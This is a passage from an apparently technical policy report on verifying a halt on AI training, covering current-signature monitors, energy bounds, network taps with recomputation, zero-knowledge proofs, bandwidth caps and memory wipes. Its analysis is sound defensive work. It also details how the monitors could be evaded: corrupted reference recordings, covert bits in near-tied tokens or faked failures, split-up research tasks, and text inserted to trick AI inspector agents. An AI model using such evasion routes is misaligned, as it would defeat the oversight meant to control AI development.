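A classifier's alarm means the work looks like training, while a signature check's alarm means only that the work doesn't look like what was declared. Kimpson's check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. It also flagged a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them, so the model never changed. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation, such as recomputing a sample of the declared work, but doesn't prove a violation.

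### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work used to train the program and set its threshold. Kimpson deliberately corrupted the reference to see how the check would fail.

| Work in the reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours | None |
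| Decode only | 164 of 188 episodes began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode to teach the program, decode and idling to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None | Silent |

In a loud failure, the check flags permitted work as suspicious. The alarm is useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong. This can happen without any dishonesty if the inspectors forget to record one of the declared jobs.

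Silent failure is more dangerous. In the last row of the table, the program had never learned what an idle chip looks like, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those windows also helped set the threshold, raising it so far that training fell below it. To the verifier, this broken monitor looked as quiet as a working one. Training during the verifier's recording can cause the same failure. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs.

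A verifier can check for silent failure with a positive control, which means running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged 100% of windows from such jobs, and the broken one in the table flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass an easy control and still miss hidden training. With the 18 extra windows in the reference, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. The control therefore has to resemble the hidden training that the verifier is worried about.

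Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rough test, a reference recorded over a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of decode windows from other days.

A halt is harder to verify if it has exceptions. If customers or safety researchers may still do some training, the reference has to include that training because it is declared work. In one of Kimpson's tests, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) made up 7% of the windows the program learned from, and the check then flagged no part of a separate fine-tuning run. A verifier would probably have to confine permitted training to dedicated accelerators and check those in another way.

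### How much hidden work the total energy allows

So far the evidence has come from the pattern of the current. A verifier could also use the total energy, because every operation costs some, and hidden work should push the total up. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an energy reading can rule out. They assumed a perfect meter and took it as given that the declared work had really run. The total is then

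energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead.

The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations but none of the other quantities. On an A100, one operation in a common number format cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values that the chip was multiplying. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept a total based on the higher figure. If the declared work actually costs the lower one, the difference leaves room for something else:

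hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × 1.09 + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The operations that needed the least energy in the experiment used about 0.51 picojoules each, so every declared operation could mask about two hidden ones. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Together, these two limits allow hidden work of at most 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than others. This limit may be unreachable in practice, but in a real demonstration the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity without using more total energy than a run with only declared work could use.

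A verifier with more access can set a tighter limit on hidden work. If it can rerun the declared work and measure the energy used, the worst case falls to 0.34, but only if it also knows the chip's clock speed. No deployable method can yet establish that speed, and without it the worst case stays near 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two model workloads the researchers measured, and that the chip never cools to its lowest idle state. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these results to whole data centers. If 0.059 did carry over to 100,000 accelerators, hidden work could use the equivalent of 5,900 of them, which is still plenty for research.

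### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable, but a large developer has a great many chips. If each of 100,000 accelerators had its own monitor with the same error rate, the result would be

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour,

or about three every second. If each took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work at any moment. Busy chips could be worse. At the upper limit for decode, 6.3 an hour, the fleet would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has the same difficulty, since an error rate of 3.06% would put about 3,000 innocent chips under suspicion at any given time.

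Better settings may reduce false alarms. Kimpson tried stricter and looser versions of the threshold and the alarm rule, and all of them caught the 188 episodes with at most a handful of false alarms. But the recordings are too short to show how rare false alarms could become. An obvious next experiment seems to be monitoring 1,000 chips for nine hours, which would provide a chip-year of data. The rate would have to be very low, because even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 11 an hour across the fleet.

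The verifier could also have inspectors respond only when at least three of the eight chips in a server raise an alarm within the same minute. If false alarms were independent, each chip would have a 1 in 528 chance of one in any minute, and 12,500 servers would together produce a false group alarm about once every three and a half hours. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a software update or a surge in traffic affects many chips at once. The rule would also miss training on one or two chips, which a halt on research would have to cover.

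A single meter for the whole site would avoid most of this work. The method that Kimpson and colleagues developed for site power needs only about two readings a second, and the disguise that best evaded it needed 93% more computing to train a small model to the same standard. However, the method looks for any steady cycle of the right speed. Bulk evaluations and servers that handle only prefill can produce one, so permitted work might set it off. It can't detect training that doesn't run in synchronized steps. Its detection results come from simulations, whereas the chip-level studies measured real hardware.

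### What remains untested, and what current cannot show

No one has yet tried the signature check on a large model or on more than one chip. Frontier models run on many chips at once, and each chip's current would show pauses for communication that don't occur on a single H200. Rahman and Tajdari's results on eight-chip machines suggest that these pauses could help the verifier, but they used a classifier and data from the chips' own counters. None of the three chip-level studies included Google's TPUs.

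Kimpson's simulated operator didn't adapt to the detector either. Its disguises were fixed in advance and left out the type that the two classifiers handled worst. The margin for error may be small, since declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68 for oddness, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. A real developer would also declare far more than three kinds of work on one small model. It might serve dozens of models with software that changes every week, and the verifier would need new recordings after each change. Every addition widens the range of patterns that count as normal.

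Larger experiments could settle most of these questions, but they probably wouldn't make it possible to tell a research agent from a customer's coding agent. In the measurements behind *From Servers to Sites*, a GPU's power closely followed the number of active requests and depended on whether the chip was reading new prompts. No experiment has compared the current drawn by chips running the two kinds of agent, but if both use the same model on the same servers, there is little reason to expect a difference.

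The monitor might detect an agent's experiments if they include training runs, because the chips used for training should depart from their declared pattern. The rest of the agent's work would look like ordinary service to users. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning might look the same if the developer performs the weight updates on other chips. A developer could stop all training and give the freed accelerators to research agents, and the current drawn by every one of those chips might still match the declaration.

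## Recording network traffic and recomputing a sample of it

A chip's current can show what kind of work the chip is doing, but not which model it is running or what that model was asked to do. A verifier can learn more by keeping a tamper-proof record of what goes into the accelerators and what comes out. It later reruns a sample of the recorded jobs and compares the results with the record. This process, called recomputation, can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer.

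### From weight snapshots to network taps

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early version of this approach for training. Software built into each accelerator occasionally records a short cryptographic fingerprint, called a commitment, of the weights in the chip's memory. Any change to the weights would change the commitment, but nobody can recover the weights from it. The developer keeps records of every training run, such as the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model, so that it can later show how the weights were produced. Inspectors collect commitments from a sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run each one belongs to. They can check the answer by rerunning a short stretch of training from one saved copy of the model and confirming that it produces the next. A commitment that the developer can't match to any declared run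 indicates undeclared training.

Shavit was concerned with large training runs, which occupy many chips for a long time and so leave plenty of snapshots. An experiment that takes an afternoon could start and finish between two snapshots. The scheme also requires the verifier to trust software inside the chips.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also uses the idea of repeating selected training steps. It describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. The customer picks some steps and some of the model's layers. The system checks that the stored records are intact, repeats the chosen calculations in a protected area of a processor, and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. This could be useful under a halt that permits some training, such as safety research or fine-tuning for customers, because permitted training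 is hard to distinguish from forbidden training by measuring electrical current.

For inference, the recent designs gather their evidence outside the accelerators, on the network cables. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows a single customer request through such a system:

1. Inspectors seal off a group of accelerators, perhaps a few hundred, so that its only links to the outside pass through network taps. A tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable.
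2. The request enters the group and the answer leaves it. The tap computes a commitment for each bundle of traffic and sends only the commitments to the verifier.
3. The developer stores the traffic itself, along with a manifest that states which request each bundle belongs to. It also records the model and settings it used.
4. At some later date, the verifier picks commitments at random. The developer has to deliver the matching traffic to a sealed set of servers inside the data center.
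5. One of those servers runs the declared model on the recorded input. It never receives the recorded answer, so it can't pass the test by copying.
6. A much simpler device compares the new answer with the recorded one. If they agree and the job was allowed, only a short confirmation leaves the sealed area.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a commitment, it fails the check immediately. If recomputation gives a different output from the one recorded, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the mismatch calls for an investigation.

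This arrangement is meant for rival states, so it duplicates nearly everything. At least three sets of servers repeat each job, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party, and the system releases a verdict only when they agree. A government checking a domestic company could skip most of this duplication. Its inspectors could install their own taps and recompute the sampled records on their own servers, under a duty of confidentiality. They would still want the commitments, which stop the company from rewriting a record after learning which ones the inspectors chose.

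### Building the tap

Copying the traffic isn't enough, because the developer could hide messages in packet fields that software fills in more or less freely, or in the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The developer and the verifier both contribute to the random numbers, so neither can use them to send a message. Glass splitters on the cables give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends.

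The storage needs are large but affordable. For 100,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year, and the verifier about 200 petabytes of commitments. Hard drives for the developer's data would cost around €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. These figures assume that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting, so a more efficient system would need far less storage.

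Sending one token per packet would also be a privacy problem. A model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could compute the commitment for each one and use the results to recover the text token by token. Bundling at least ten tokens into each commitment makes this kind of guessing impractical.

The gateway is still a design. Its designers expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months. They point to similar equipment already in use, such as the taps the German stock exchange uses to timestamp trades. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, so a working version would need dedicated hardware or much faster software.

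A more basic limitation is that the taps record only what crosses the boundary of a sealed group. A few hundred accelerators inside one group could train a model together without sending any gradients through a tap. The taps only make it difficult to get the finished model out.

### How many records to check

Recomputing every request would take roughly a second data center, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the records is false, meaning that the declared job did not produce the recorded output. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *f*, and a sample of *n* records contains only honest ones with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

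detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,000, it has a 95% chance of catching the developer. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a sample of 3,000 works equally well for a small data center and a very large one.

The table applies this to the example fleet in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which has 200,000 accelerators and answers about 17 billion requests a day. The last column assumes that a false record takes as much computing as an accurate one.

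| False share of records | Checks needed for 95% detection | False records a day | Accelerators occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 170 million | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 17 million | 200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.7 million | 20 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 170,000 | 2 |

The chance of catching a developer that keeps cheating also grows with time. With 3,000 checks a day, a developer that falsifies 0.01% of its records has a 26% chance of being caught on any one day and a 95% chance over ten days. A halt would probably last for months, so steady cheating on this scale would be very risky.

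False alarms are much less of a burden here than for current monitors, which could produce several every second across a large fleet. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to match because of a hardware fault, 3,000 checks a day would give about two false mismatches a week, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one properly.

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample and that every false record in it fails the test. It also counts records regardless of size. If a developer could declare a month of secret training as one enormous record among billions of small ones, random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

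### Why an honest repeat can differ

Two identical requests to a language model often get different answers, partly because the software deliberately adds randomness when it picks each token. The developer can make those choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence.

The rest comes from rounding. Accelerators keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A forward pass contains billions of additions. The differences are usually tiny, but occasionally they change which of two almost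 equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two answers diverge from there.

For a while this seemed to force verifiers to accept approximate matches. *TOPLOC*, for example, takes compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate values that tolerate differences between types of GPU. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But a dishonest developer can hide some things within the tolerance, and a developer that fails a check can blame rounding.

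Much of the variation is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports tests of several families of open models on ordinary serving software, mostly with prompts of around 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical chips of the same type. The conditions that matter are the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer splits the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer has to log one extra number for each forward pass.

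The exceptions were a few models that store their weights as small whole numbers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. A routine in their software adds up partial results in the order they arrive, and nobody can reproduce that order afterward. A different version of the routine removed the problem for one of the affected models.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. In its best result, the program predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly for one block of a model with 4 billion weights. A verifier could therefore check a developer's work without owning the same chips or trusting them. The program doesn't cover Google's TPUs, and it doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and which most frontier developers now build. Repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts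 models did match on real GPUs, so supporting them is probably more a matter of engineering than of finding a new idea.

None of these tests covered training. The backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can switch to repeatable versions of these operations, and some already do because this makes errors easier to trace.

The developer could instead install serving software that gives the same result for any batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, equivalent to losing the output of 20,000 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with the software for its V4 model. Logging the batch size avoids this slowdown.

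The effect of batch size on rounding also has a security benefit. A dishonest developer might add unlogged requests to a batch and use the results for research. The extra requests change the batch size, which changes the rounding of the answers to the logged requests, so the recomputed answers no longer match the recorded ones. This check doesn't work with software that gives the same result for any batch size.

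Even with ordinary software, batch size sometimes has no effect on rounding. When Cankaya tested prefill, the effect vanished for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. He cites usage data that put the average prompt at about 5,400 tokens, so the test would fail at that stage for many real prompts. Where the effect does appear, it depends only on the number of other requests in the batch, not their contents, so the verifier can detect an undeclared request but can't tell what it was for.

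Cankaya considers checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, answered by a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Repeating the computation takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three server processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day. Imitating a GPU's rounding multiplies the work by at least ten, so the same job would need 30 or more processors, which is still trivial for a company with 100,000 accelerators.

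### What the remaining error can carry

If the verifier accepts approximate matches between recorded and recomputed outputs, the developer can hide messages in the outputs, creating a covert channel out of the data center. Suppose the verifier accepts either of two nearly tied tokens at some point in an answer. The developer's software can choose the first to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1. The customer notices nothing, but an accomplice outside the data center who receives the answer can read the message.

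*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, makes this quantity the thing to measure. In its design, all traffic from a sealed group passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier then challenges the developer to show that some permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The usual measure from information theory would be

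unexplained bits = −log₂(probability that the recomputation gives to the recorded token).

If the permitted computation gives the recorded token a probability of 50%, the choice of token can carry one bit. At 99.9% it can carry about 0.0014 bits, and at 100% it can carry none.

The paper offers three ways to do the recomputation without exposing secrets. The developer can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof.

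*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how large the leak would be with approximate matching. Without any check, each token could carry about 17 bits. Drawing on experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, the paper puts the remainder after recomputation at about 0.1 bits. That sounds negligible, but 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak

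200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This assumes the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the accomplice can collect all the answers. Exact recomputation would close most of this channel.

A developer could also fake hardware failures to leak data, since the point at which an answer breaks off can encode up to 13 bits. A fleet of this size might have about 96 unexpected failures a day, which would allow roughly 1,000 bits a day, far too little to smuggle out a model.

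A thousand bits a day may be enough for research, though. A researcher testing a new training method needs only the result, not the trained model, and "method 14 lowered the loss by 3%" fits into about 30 bits. A thousand bits could therefore carry more than 30 such results a day. The taps were designed to guard against stolen models and large secret projects, and they do that well. To stop small experiments, the verifier would have to prevent the hidden computation itself, because it can't realistically block every bit that might report the outcome.

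Hidden messages can also enter through prompts. The gateway does not limit them, because users can write whatever they like. An accomplice could pose as a customer and send instructions for the next experiment.

### Limiting the size of each piece

Recomputation shows that a program turned a certain input into a certain output, but the program could be training a model. A verifier who can read the code can look for training, although a determined developer might disguise it. If the recomputation takes place on servers that only the developer controls, the verifier never sees the code.

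Reuter and colleagues (2026) suggest a way around this. The developer first commits to a frozen copy of the model and its serving software. It then divides all its recorded traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. Both the input and the output must be small, and producing the output from the input and the frozen copy must take little computing. Nothing else may carry over from one pair to the next. The verifier samples pairs and checks that the developer can reproduce them within these limits.

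Customer requests fit these limits easily, since the text of a million-token conversation takes up about 2 megabytes. A large training run doesn't fit, whether or not the developer splits it up. As a single piece, it needs far too much data and computing. If the developer splits it into steps, each step needs the weights from the previous step and the running averages that training software keeps for every weight. This state isn't part of the frozen copy, so it counts as input, and for a very large model it comes to 10 or 20 terabytes.

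The table compares some jobs with limits set at a single conversation of a million tokens. It assumes a large model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, and about two operations per weight per token for inference and six for training.

| Job, declared as one piece | Input | Multiple of the data limit | Multiple of the computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation of 1 million tokens | 2 MB | 1 | 1 |
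| Training the large model on 1 trillion tokens | 2 TB | 1 million | 3 million |
| A single step of that run, on 1 million tokens | 10–20 TB | 5–10 million | 3 |
| Testing a method on a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens | 4 GB | 2,000 | 6 |

The two middle rows show why the proposal looks promising against large runs. A developer might compress the training state or update only a few of the weights, but the savings would have to reach a factor of several million.

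The last row is more troubling for a halt on research. A small experiment comfortably exceeds the data limit, by a factor of 2,000, but exceeds the computing limit by a factor of only six. If the training text were already in the frozen copy, or if the model wrote it as part of the job, the data limit would no longer help, and the developer would only have to cut the experiment's computation to a sixth. The verifier could set a lower limit for ordinary requests and treat very long ones separately. With a computing limit based on 10,000 tokens, the same experiment would be 600 times too large. The verifier should also inspect the frozen copy for anything that serving customers doesn't require.

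These limits don't restrict inference for research. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks would stay within the limits, and only the weight updates would break them. A developer with some unmonitored compute could therefore do the updates there and use the monitored fleet for everything else.

### Proofs that hide the weights

Recomputation requires somebody to run the developer's model a second time on servers that the verifier trusts. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for this second run. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets the verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private numbers in it, in this case the model's weights.

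The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. When the verifier challenges a request, the developer's software expresses the forward pass as a long list of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed weights. The verifier's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. A developer that used another model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

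In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and therefore infeasible for large models. An older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Many such systems prove a single forward pass, but a model needs one for every token it generates. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to all the tokens generated in response to a prompt.

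The compute required fell sharply in November 2026, when *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and lists checks on AI pacing among its possible uses. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. The comparison used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

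On a single H100, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second, more than 40 times zkLLM's rate on an older chip. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and the verifier can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. The developer must also prepare a commitment to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and can be used for about 16 million requests.

Proving every answer at these rates would require 72 to 94 times the developer's whole fleet, but proving a sample would take far less compute. A daily sample of 3,000 requests with 6,000 tokens each contains 18 million tokens. Proving them would take one H100 about 45 hours, so two could keep up, assuming that the speed holds for longer requests. A model with 100 billion active weights might require a dozen GPUs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reached a similar conclusion even with zkLLM's much slower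 proofs, estimating that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could rule out a false share above 0.028% in one day. If the verifier accepts a sample, the high overhead seems to matter less than most discussions of these proofs suggest.

Speakers at a verification workshop expected further improvement. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a University of Illinois researcher thought real-time proofs of frontier models were becoming plausible for the coming years.

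Some problems would remain even if the proofs took no extra compute. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded decimals, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the customer received. The verifier would then have to tolerate small differences, as it does with approximate recomputation. A proof system could imitate the GPU's rounding exactly, but nobody has yet shown how to do that efficiently. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, even though they hide the weights.

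The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol rejects false claims, and they wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. But Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anyone relying on the proofs would want their own experts to do this, because an error in the checking software could let a false proof through unnoticed.

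Proofs of training are less advanced. They would have to cover the backward pass and the weight updates as well as the forward pass, over a calculation that lasts for weeks. Researchers have proposed such proofs for frontier models and aim to add only a few percent to the cost of a run, since developers would be unlikely to accept a doubling. Before FlashProve, proof systems for AI had handled models with only up to about 13 billion weights, and they covered inference or light fine-tuning. If proofs of training become affordable, they could show that a permitted run used the declared data and settings, but they couldn't reveal an undeclared run.

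### What a match establishes

A match between the recomputed and recorded outputs is strong evidence about a single job. If the recomputation is exact, the verifier learns that the declared model and software produce the recorded output from the recorded input. If the verifier has already approved the model, it also knows that the developer didn't use an unreleased successor for that job. No method tested so far can provide this evidence from measurements of power or current.

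A large number of matches is weaker evidence of what else the accelerators did. If customers need only half of a fleet's capacity at night, the other half could run experiments inside the sealed groups while every record still matches. The verifier can compare the number of tokens in the records with the number the chips could have produced, and ask the developer to switch off any chips that aren't needed. It could also combine the taps with bandwidth caps and regular memory wipes, which make it harder for hidden work to build up from one day to the next.

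Recomputation also doesn't reveal the purpose of a request. Suppose the developer's research agent asks an approved model to redesign a training method. The request passes through the tap, the developer declares it honestly, and the recomputation matches. The record is accurate, so it doesn't count toward *f* in the sampling formula, and checking more records wouldn't help.

Unlike a current meter, a network tap records the content of requests, so someone could read the sampled ones and judge what they were for. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests using inspector agents, which are AI models that read the records inside the sealed area and release only a verdict. It mentions a protocol that keeps private text from leaking by limiting the inspector's answers to "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Because the developer has to keep the records, better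 models could inspect them again later, so a developer that wants to disguise its requests has to fool those models too.

A developer could still try to split a research project into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks, or insert text to trick the inspector into approving the work. Because customers also ask for help with training scripts, the inspector would need to know who sent each request. The recorded traffic may include an account number, but the developer issues the accounts and keeps the records of who owns them.

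## Limiting bandwidth and wiping memory so that training becomes impractical

Meters, taps and recomputation are ways to detect forbidden work. A government could also make large training runs impractically slow by limiting communication between a data center's racks. Chatbots would run much as before, because text inference depends on that communication far less than training does.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, monitored accelerators would at first run only inference on approved models, and verified training would come later. To enforce the inference-only limit, inspectors would remove the fast network between racks, cap the remaining traffic, wipe memory regularly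 and recompute a sample of the outputs.

### How slow is slow enough

These measures don't have to stop training completely, because a developer may have some unmonitored compute elsewhere. Once training on the monitored accelerators is slow enough, most of the remaining training happens on the unmonitored ones, and slowing the rest further gains little. That point comes at roughly

useful slowdown = 1 ÷ unmonitored share of compute.

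The AI Futures Project hopes that only 0.1% of compute will escape monitoring, in which case it is worth slowing training by a factor of 1,000. If 5% escapes, slowing training by a factor of 20 achieves most of the benefit.

### Removing cables and capping traffic

The simplest step is to remove the cables of the backend network. An inspector can see that they are gone without learning anything about the developer's models. Customers would notice little, but some serving software sends a conversation's cache (the intermediate values that save a model from reprocessing the whole text) between racks, and the developer would have to rewrite that software to keep each conversation in one rack.

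The frontend network would still connect the racks. If it were a quarter as fast as the backend, exchanging gradients would take only four times as long. So the verifier also has to cap each rack's traffic with simple devices on the cables.

The table gives the time to send an update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, for example, sending the update takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

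| Connection | Speed | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|
| Backend network | 400 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |
| Ordinary internet link | 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours |
| Loose cap | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| Tight cap | 100 KB/s | 116 days |

The tight cap, from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is five times the bandwidth the author estimates a rack needs for text. The author thinks governments could securely remove the backend cables and install caps this tight with a year of lead time.

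Ordinary training would be impossible at these speeds, but the DiLoCo family of methods needs much less communication. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes the largest public example, Covenant 72B, which has 72 billion weights. About 20 separate groups, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Clark thinks the model would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

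Covenant's groups exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If the same recipe worked for a model with a trillion weights, and each step took ten seconds, every five minutes of computing would produce an update of about 27 gigabytes. Sending it under the loose cap would take 46 minutes and make training about ten times slower, which falls short of even a factor of 20. Under the tight cap, sending it would take more than three days and make training about 900 times slower, which is close to the factor of 1,000.

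Both figures are rough. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators has about 1,000 racks, and nobody has published a run with nearly that many copies of a frontier model. The method might work less well at that scale, or developers might improve it. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication than pretraining, so these limits slow it less.

Tight caps would cause problems for some customers. A single video stream of five megabits a second uses 625 kilobytes a second, six times the allowance for a whole rack. Services that generate video and agents that continuously watch a screen would need separate racks with looser caps, and the verifier would have to check those racks more closely by other means.

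Caps also don't limit communication inside a rack, where dense copper links join the chips. Under the optimistic assumptions that MIRI's drafters used for small clusters, a rack equivalent to 100 H100s could perform 10²² operations in a little over a day and 10²⁴ in about four months. That is slow by frontier standards, but the rack could still exceed the drafters' limit without sending any gradients through a capped cable.

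### Wiping memory and reloading approved models

Regular memory wipes would interrupt a run of that kind. After each wipe, the developer reloads the approved models through a fast channel, and the verifier checks them against commitments made earlier. A one-terabyte model takes about 20 seconds to load at 400 gigabits a second. Everything else has to leave the rack before the wipe and come back through the capped connection, so

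largest hidden state carried over = bandwidth cap × time between wipes.

The tight cap allows 30 megabytes of data transfer between wipes if they happen every five minutes, and 8.6 gigabytes if they happen daily. The full training state of a very large model is over a thousand times bigger than even the daily figure.

The verifier can't take the developer's word that the memory is empty. It can, however, require the machine to fill that memory with data that leaves no room for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how this works:

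1. The verifier sends a short random key, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. Sending the numbers themselves would take two to three hours for the 500 terabytes in a rack.
2. The machine overwrites its memory with the results.
3. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

A developer could keep a hidden model in memory where some of the numbers should be, then recalculate the missing numbers on request. To prevent this, the method makes each number depend on many others. In the tests, recovering a missing number took at least 65,536 steps of the calculation, and a processor could do about 40,900 steps in a millisecond. All the memory also has to be full at the same time, or the developer could move its data from one disk to another ahead of the wipe.

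Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping the working memory and accelerator memory in one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes.

Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes would take about 24 hours. That figure is extrapolated from this one drive, although some accounts of the test describe a whole rack that took 24 hours to wipe and still had more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Amodo Design expects a minimal operating system to reduce the unwipeable memory to less than a gigabyte, but it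 still has to work out how to keep the GPU drivers small.

Splitting the 15 terabytes across 15 such drives could ease the disk problem. If the machine could fill them all at once, the job might take under two hours. The developer could also keep disks outside the racks, where their data would have to pass through the bandwidth cap.

Even without disks, each wipe would interrupt a rack for 43 minutes, so one wipe a day would take up 3% of its time and one every eight hours would take up 9%. Wiping every few minutes would be impractical at this speed. Wipes would also disrupt customers by erasing open conversations. If a rack were handling 1,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, reloading the text through the tight bandwidth cap would take another 33 minutes. The verifier could let recorded conversations use the fast channel, but that would open another route for smuggling data in.

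Daily wipes would do little to stop small experiments, such as the earlier example of testing a training method on a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens. The training text is about 4 gigabytes, which takes 11 hours to enter a rack under the tight cap, and the training then takes a few minutes. Each rack could finish one such experiment a day, or about 1,000 across the fleet, unless recomputation exposed them. Wipes every few minutes would erase the text long before it had all arrived.

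### Proving that declared work fills the machine

A verifier can also limit hidden work by showing that customers' requests already use nearly all of the machines' capacity. It recomputes a sample of the outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them, and measures the accelerator time and memory this takes. It then scales these measurements up to all the recorded requests and subtracts the total from the machines' capacity. The remainder is the most that hidden work could have used. The method is called proof of work when it measures computation and proof of memory when it measures memory.

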